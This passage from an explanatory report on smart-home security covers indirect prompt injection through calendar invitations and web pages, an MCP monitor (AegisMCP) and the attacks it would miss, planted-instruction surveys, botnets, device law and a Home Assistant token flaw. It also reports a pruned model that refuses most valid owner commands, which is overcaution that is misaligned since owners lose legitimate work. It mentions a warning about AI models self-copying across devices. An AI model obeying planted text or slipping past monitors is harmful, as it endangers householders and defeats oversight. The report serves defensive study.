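Some harmful sequences consist entirely of permitted commands. A monitor can look for these by recording which tools the assistant uses and in what order. *AegisMCP* (Zhan, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) describes such a monitor for homes that use MCP. It records each added server, tool call and transfer of data to the internet. Every ten seconds it scores the recent pattern of events for unusual destinations, long chains of calls and new servers. It does not read the contents of messages.

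The researchers wrote three kinds of attack. The first reads a configuration file, summarises it and sends the summary to an outside address, with a harmless step in between to disguise the attack. The second adds a malicious MCP server and keeps using its tools. The third misuses devices, for instance by unlocking a door at night, silently using a camera or switching off an alarm.

The test home ran Home Assistant on a small computer with 19 emulated devices, including two locks and a thermostat, plus one real camera with a siren. The test used one to two days of generated household activity, and about 10% of the sessions were attacks. With a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 2% of harmless sessions, the monitor caught 55.7% of the attacks, compared with 12.7% for a detector that used only network traffic.

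The accuracy figures cover data theft and malicious servers. The researchers ran the door, camera and alarm scenarios separately, so the 55.7% does not measure how often the monitor would catch someone unlocking a door. The monitor would probably miss the calendar attack on a window, because that attack makes one ordinary tool call, adds no server and sends nothing to a new address. Any alert would also come after the action, because the monitor waits for each ten-second interval to end.

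Zhan and colleagues report 0.072 false alarms an hour, or about 12 a week, which would be tolerable in a small office but annoying in a home. This figure is hard to reconcile with the 2% limit on the false-alarm rate. At exactly 2%, it implies fewer than four harmless sessions an hour, yet the generated data contained tens of thousands of sessions. The false-alarm rate in the test may have been well below the limit, or the hourly figure may have been calculated on a different basis.

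Attacks would also be much rarer in a real home. At the test's 10%, with a 2% false-alarm rate, about three in four alarms would be real:

(0.10 × 0.557) / (0.10 × 0.557 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 76%

If one session in 10,000 were an attack, the same calculation would make about 0.3% of alarms real, or one in 360. An owner who had investigated the first hundred alarms would probably stop checking them.

The emulated home showed that the software sees the right events and runs on cheap hardware. It is less informative about false alarms, because scripted activity does not include visitors, Wi-Fi outages or newly bought lamps. The labels also came from rules such as "adds a server and then uses it", and the monitor looks for the same pattern, so its task was easier than recognising an attack that nobody had described. The researchers accept that their emulation does not reproduce the full behaviour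 of such attacks.

### Running the model at home

A model that runs on the owner's computer can keep emails and camera images away from an AI company, but it still reads any instructions a stranger has planted in them. If the model can open the window, those instructions can still lead it to do so.

The same design can protect privacy and resist prompt injection. Willison notes that CaMeL's quarantined model has an easier task than the planning model, so it could be a small model running at home. The planning model could then run in the cloud and see only the owner's requests. This protects privacy because private text stays in the house, and it resists injection because the model reading that text has no tools. A single local model with all the tools would protect only privacy, and not fully if one of those tools could send data out.

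Small models can also make more mistakes. For *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026), Zhang, Lange and colleagues in Amazon's Alexa group removed parts of four models so they would need less computing power, then retrained them on household commands. Removing half of a conventional model reduced its accuracy in choosing the device by an average of 24.2 percentage points, and its accuracy in choosing the operation by 21.1.

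Heavy cuts also made one model refuse more valid commands. Removing half of the model raised its refusal rate from 7.7% to between 56.2% and 80.8% in the two cases the researchers highlight. It looked very safe on impossible requests because it rejected nearly everything. A different type of model, which uses only some of its parts for each word, lost 70% of those parts with almost no change in accuracy, so a model small enough for a home need not be inaccurate. The study did not test prompt injection, and a model that often refuses its owner's commands may still follow malicious instructions in a well-worded email.

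### What product law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act lists "smart home general purpose virtual assistants" as important products, together with smart locks, security cameras and alarms. Important products must meet the same security requirements as an ordinary connected lamp, but the classification changes how makers must demonstrate compliance. Makers can assess an important product themselves if they follow recognised European standards or certification. Otherwise, an outside body must examine it.

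The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, but most of it does not apply yet. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, giving a first warning within 24 hours. The product design requirements are due to apply from 11 December 2027. A demonstration that a researcher runs on their own account, like the attacks on Gemini, would not by itself have to be reported as active exploitation.

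From that date, makers will have to assess the risks of their products and, where relevant, protect commands from manipulation that the user has not authorised. An invitation that opens a window seems to be manipulation of this kind. The Act also covers cloud services that a product needs to function, so a maker could not avoid it by running the model on a server. But the Act does not mention prompt injection, and does not require separate planning or a fingerprint for a lock. A maker might argue that a classifier and a spoken confirmation are enough. Regulators and the standards will have to settle how much protection the risk requires.

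The Act also bars products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. A strict reading could exclude any assistant that sometimes obeys planted text, but authorities are unlikely to apply it that way. They may find it easier to act on a particular flaw, such as a confirmation that accepts the wrong "yes". Free software that volunteers supply outside any commercial activity is largely exempt, so an owner's unofficial MCP server may not be covered.

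Britain's security rules for smart devices have applied since 29 April 2024. They ban default passwords shared by many devices, and require manufacturers to publish a contact for reporting flaws and to say how long they will provide security updates. The password ban addresses the weakness that the Mirai botnet used. None of the three rules limits what an authorised assistant may do.

The United States has no comparable federal law for consumer devices. The Federal Communications Commission adopted a voluntary labelling scheme, the Cyber Trust Mark, in 2024. California has required connected devices to have reasonable security features since 2020. A unique password is one way to comply if people can log in to the device from outside the home network. A lamp could meet the British and Californian rules and still be switched on by an assistant that follows an instruction in a neighbour's email.

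## Attacks seen so far, and how the old and new paths compare

Researchers have opened windows and started boilers with planted text, but only on their own accounts and equipment. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public case of a criminal using a language model assistant to operate devices in someone else's home, though one could exist in a police file or a little-noticed local news story. Over the same period, attackers have taken over millions of household devices by older methods.

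### Why a case might go unnoticed

If an owner comes home to an open window, the hub's history may show that the assistant opened it and when. A genuine request would leave much the same entry, because Home Assistant's record of a tool call does not identify the text that prompted it. To recognise an attack, somebody would have to compare the entry with the conversation and the invitation while all three still exist. Most owners would probably blame a relative or a faulty automation. Google is better placed to investigate an attack on Gemini, because the invitation, the conversation and the command all pass through its servers.

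A simple calculation shows how much the lack of cases can rule out. If n attacks succeed and each has an independent probability d of becoming public, the chance that none becomes public is:

(1 − d)^n

If one attack in 100 becomes public, the chance that 300 successful attacks would produce no public case is about 5%. If one in ten becomes public, the chance is about the same for 29 attacks. Both rates are invented, but they suggest that the lack of public cases is weak evidence against a few dozen attacks by former partners and much stronger evidence against a campaign that hit thousands of homes. A large campaign would also be easier to spot, because many accounts would receive similar text.

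### Planted instructions on the open web

Some ordinary web pages already contain planted instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 telltale phrases. Many of the 27,860 matches came from tutorials and news stories about prompt injection, so the researchers checked the matches, partly by hand. They found 12,075 real cases on 9,676 pages, or about one in every 124,000 addresses searched.

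Two services that scan internet-connected servers supplied another 3,312 instances. The researchers sorted the combined 15,387 by aim, and some had more than one:

| Aim | Instances |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the model, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Revealing that a visitor is an AI bot | 3,096 |
| Replacing the model's task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 |
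| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Extracting secrets or hidden instructions | 13 |

None of the categories is about home devices. The closest match is a group of 157 instances, counted under disruption, in which someone tried to make a model run commands such as deleting a database.

In the web crawl, site operators placed 80.6% of the instances on their own sites, often to keep automated readers from copying their material. Only 220, or 1.8%, came from visitors, for example in comments. A visitor's comment is more like a malicious email or invitation than an operator's text is, because the attacker puts text in a place that another person controls.

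Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the instructions on 13 models that had to summarise the pages. They gave each model each page in four formats. The models followed the instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models reading plain text. Closed models, such as GPT, followed the instruction in 0.6% of runs and pointed out the injection in 25.1%. In six runs, a model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

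These rates reflect the texts now on the web more than what a skilled attacker could do. The automated attack that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 about half the time used text refined against the model. The summarising models also had no tools to misuse. But the plain-text result is relevant to the home, because a calendar title lacks the page structure that helped models recognise hidden instructions.

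Google ran its own search on the same public collection of web pages, which grows by two to three billion pages a month. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's finding that most of the people who wrote the injected prompts seemed to be running experiments or pranks. Some pages contained instructions for an assistant to delete all the files on its user's computer, though Google thought this simple attack was unlikely to work. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

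Four such periods in a row would triple the number in a year, but a single comparison cannot establish a trend. Khodayari and colleagues say Google gave no estimate of how common injections are, so the increase could be from a very small base. Traps for AI agents are still rare, at one page in 124,000, although Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* described the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with them.

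Neither search included private email or calendars, which a web crawler cannot read, so the results do not cover the route used to open the window in Tel Aviv. The figures could be too low even for the web, because Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrases, mostly in English, and would miss an instruction that used none of them. They cite *Fooling AI Agents*, a report from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, for examples of instructions that site owners had disguised.

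### Botnets of televisions and cameras

Google sued the operators of BadBox 2.0 in July 2025. Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) described it as the largest known botnet of internet-connected televisions, with more than 10 million devices. The malware was already on the devices when people bought them. The lawsuit evidently did not shut the botnet down for good. Udinmwen's *A new malware network is generating 40 billion fake ad requests* (2026) reported in November 2026 that BadBox was back, producing 40 billion fake ad requests every day.

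Criminals also earn money from these devices by selling access to them as residential proxies, which pass a customer's internet traffic through someone's home so it appears to come from an ordinary household. The customer may be scraping websites or breaking into accounts, while the owner of the television box is unaware.

A botnet called Kimwolf used the proxies to get past home routers, which normally block unsolicited connections from outside. Its operators sent commands through a proxy device already inside the home, and the proxy service passed them on to other devices on the same network. By January, Kimwolf had spread to more than two million devices, according to Krebs (2026). Dozens of proxy companies later fixed the flaw, which split the botnet into smaller ones.

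In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against Kimwolf and three other botnets. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* reports that the four had infected more than three million devices, mostly video recorders, cameras and routers. According to court documents, the botnets issued more than 316,000 attack commands. Some attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, nearly 50 times the traffic that Mirai sent to Krebs on Security in 2016.

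In another botnet, XCPE, the attacker was the maker of the devices. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes with high confidence that the Chinese manufacturer Videostrong deliberately put a backdoor in more than 1.3 million television boxes and sold access to criminals. *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026) explains that the boxes passed Google's security tests because they loaded the malware only after the owner first switched them on. Google has since closed that gap. It also took down the servers behind the criminals' software, which it expected would cut the criminals off from at least 10 million more devices.

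The operators of these botnets, like Mirai's, mostly wanted internet connections. But an infected television box is already inside the home network, unlike the sender of an email. If the owner runs the unofficial Hass-MCP server in its open network mode, an infected box could probably use it to control the home. This would not require prompt injection, though there is no sign that a botnet has tried it.

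### Failures in makers' clouds

In early 2026, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer a new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers and extracted the token for that one machine. Lichtenberg (2026) reported that the servers then treated Azdoufal as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries.

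The vacuums and DJI's cloud exchanged messages through a relay that sorted them by topic. According to DroneXL (2026), the relay checked that a user had a valid token but did not limit which topics that user could read. Azdoufal could therefore receive live pictures, sound and floor plans from strangers' homes. A post reproduced in Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* put the number of affected devices above 10,000. It said that outsiders could also steer the vacuums, and that DJI had fixed the fault by 11 February.

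Azdoufal found a larger failure a few months later. Meari Technology makes cameras and baby monitors that other companies sell under more than 300 brand names (Underhill, 2026, *Over 1 Million Baby Monitors, Security Cameras Exposed Through Meari Flaws*). A single key taken from Meari's Android app gave access to 1.1 million of them, according to PetaPixel's *Anyone Could Have Been Watching Your Kids on Certain Baby Monitors* (2026). Choosing a long password and a well-reviewed brand would not have made an owner any safer.

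Azdoufal reported these flaws instead of exploiting them, so the two cases show only what was possible. The CameraSwarm campaign is a clearer example of crime. Between 17 June and 22 July 2026, its operators took over more than 14,500 Dahua cameras, most of them in Ukraine and Russia (ThaiCERT's *Hackers Compromise More Than 14,500 Dahua Cameras in 35-Day CameraSwarm Campaign* (2026)). They exploited software flaws, guessed passwords, and generated recovery codes from the cameras' serial numbers. It is unclear how many of the cameras were in homes.

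The security company Hunt.io found the operators' logs and captured pictures in a working folder they had left open on a server. Without that mistake, the owners of 14,500 cameras might never have learned of the campaign. Attacks through assistants may also have gone undiscovered, so the lack of known cases doesn't show that there have been none.

### A token taken through a weather widget

Home Assistant had a token problem of its own in 2026. Its phone apps contained a flaw with the catalogue number CVE-2026-44698, which allowed a web page to steal the owner's access token. heise online's *Home Assistant* describes the attack:

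1. The owner adds a card to a Home Assistant dashboard that displays an outside web page, such as a weather widget.
2. An attacker runs that website or breaks into it.
3. The owner opens the dashboard in the phone app. Code in the outside page escapes its frame, runs in the main part of the app, and sends the attacker the access token.
4. The attacker uses the token to send commands to the hub with the owner's rights. If the owner is an administrator, those rights cover the whole hub.

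OSV's *CVE-2026-44698* (29 May 2026) rates the severity as high, at 8.3 out of 10, but also describes the attack as complex and dependent on an action by the user. Few homes would have met every condition, and heise online mentioned no victims.

Version 2026.4.4 of the Android app and version 2026.4.1 of the iPhone app fix the flaw. Owners who cannot update can remove the web page cards. Updating the app would not cancel a token that an attacker had already taken.

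This resembles indirect prompt injection in that the owner lets outside content into a program that can control the home. But an update can stop the token theft completely, because software can enforce a boundary between a frame and the rest of an app. No update so far has made a language model separate the text of an invitation from the owner's request as reliably.

The iPhone app had a second flaw. It could connect to the hub's internal address on networks the owner had not approved, possibly exposing the token and sensor data. OSV's *CVE-2026-55844* (2026) appeared in June 2026, but the fix was in version 2025.5.0, so owners who kept the app up to date had it long before the flaw became public.

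### Five paths compared

The worst results in this table can happen only if the home has a suitable device and the attacker's permissions cover it. The times are rough estimates based on past cases.

| Path | What the attacker needs | Distance | User action | Cost per extra victim | Worst physical result | Who can fix it, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected device | A weak password, a software flaw, or a maker that installs malware | Usually anywhere | None after buying the device | Almost nothing | Misuse of the device, or of a hub it can reach without a login | The maker, in days to months; nobody, if the maker is the attacker or has stopped updates |
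| Stolen account or token | A password, a token, or a flaw in a maker's cloud | Anywhere | None, or opening a doctored link or page | Low; almost nothing if one key opens many homes | An unlocked door, and a rule that unlocks it again | The owner, in minutes after noticing; the maker, in days to months |
| Over-privileged app | An app that people want to install | Anywhere | Installing the app | Almost nothing | A planted door code | The hub's provider; stricter reviews take months, new permissions longer |
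| False voice command | Sound or light that reaches the microphone, or a fake skill | Up to 110 metres in laser tests; anywhere through a skill or broadcast | None, or opening the skill | High if each home needs a visit; low for a skill | An unlocked door or open garage | The maker; blocking a known recording takes days, but better microphones require new speakers |
| Indirect prompt injection | Text, and a way to get it to the victim | Anywhere | Asking about mail, events or messages, and often replying | Almost nothing | An open window in tests; an unlocked door if the assistant can unlock it | The assistant's provider, in three to six months for the known methods; nobody has a complete fix |

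Indirect prompt injection is unusual because the attacker needs no flaw in any device, no account and no installed app. Its range and low cost are more common, since an infected device or a malicious app has both.

Google can repair Gemini on its own servers, so a fix reaches every home at once, whereas a camera with a weak password may stay in use for years. But because these homes share the same assistant, a text that gets past Gemini's defences in one home will probably work in many others until the fix arrives.

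A low cost per message does not make a mass attack worthwhile. The expected number of homes affected is:

homes affected = messages × share whose owners trigger the text × share with a suitable device × share of attempts that work

Suppose an attacker sends a million invitations. If 5% of recipients ask about their calendar and give the right reply, 2% of those have a motorised window that the assistant can open, and 1% of attempts work, about ten windows open. The attacker probably does not know the addresses, and so could not rob the houses. A botnet operator, however, can make as much money from a television box in an unknown location as from any other.

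These shares are invented, and the last one is the most likely to change. If somebody found a bypass that worked half the time, the same million invitations would open 500 windows. The calculation is also different for a former partner, who knows the address, the devices and perhaps the owner's habits, and needs to send only one message. The first real cases may therefore be attacks by someone the victim knows, which are also the least likely to become public.

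### Which danger is greater

Schneier (2026) wrote of the DJI case in *Hacking a Robot Vacuum* that "the IoT is horribly insecure, but we already knew that." Events in 2025 and 2026 support this view, as ordinary flaws exposed more than a million cameras and botnets held many millions of devices. Given those numbers, an owner with limited time would do better to replace a suspicious television box than to worry about attacks through calendar invitations.

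However, the botnet figures mostly count stolen internet connections, and the camera cases concern privacy. Hardly any involve an intruder unlocking a door or starting a heater. The ten million infected boxes and the zero known victims of prompt injection therefore measure different harms. There is little public evidence of physical harm inside the home from either ordinary flaws or prompt injection, so the argument that ordinary flaws are worse depends more on how common and easy to exploit they are than on recorded physical harm.

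The opposing view is that the risk from planted messages will grow. Assistants are gaining permissions quickly, most recently with the December release of Home Assistant. Each new permission increases the most harm a planted message can do, while the message remains just as easy to write. Attacks could also become profitable, for example if assistants gain the power to pay for things or if criminals find a way to extort people whose heating they control.

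Attacks will probably increase for these reasons, but it is harder to predict how many will succeed. The strongest models resist crude injections well, and providers can require users to confirm actions or deny the assistant access to the riskiest devices. Google did the latter when it earlier refused to let Gemini unlock doors, which made the assistant somewhat less convenient.

AI may also make the older paths easier to use. Azdoufal used a coding assistant to reach the vacuums, and criminals can use the same tools. In October 2026 Anthropic warned that small AI models may be months away from copying themselves across cheap, badly secured devices (Barrett (2026), in *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*). *Hackers’ new weapon could soon hide in your smart home* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the warning did not surprise a professor of computer engineering.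 Such a model would spread through weak passwords and unpatched software, much as Mirai did, so better AI would not necessarily make planted text more dangerous than the older paths.

An attacker can also combine the old and new paths. Somebody who steals the email password of an owner's friend could send the owner an invitation from the friend's account, and Google Calendar's known-sender setting would accept it. This could work even if the friend has no smart-home devices.
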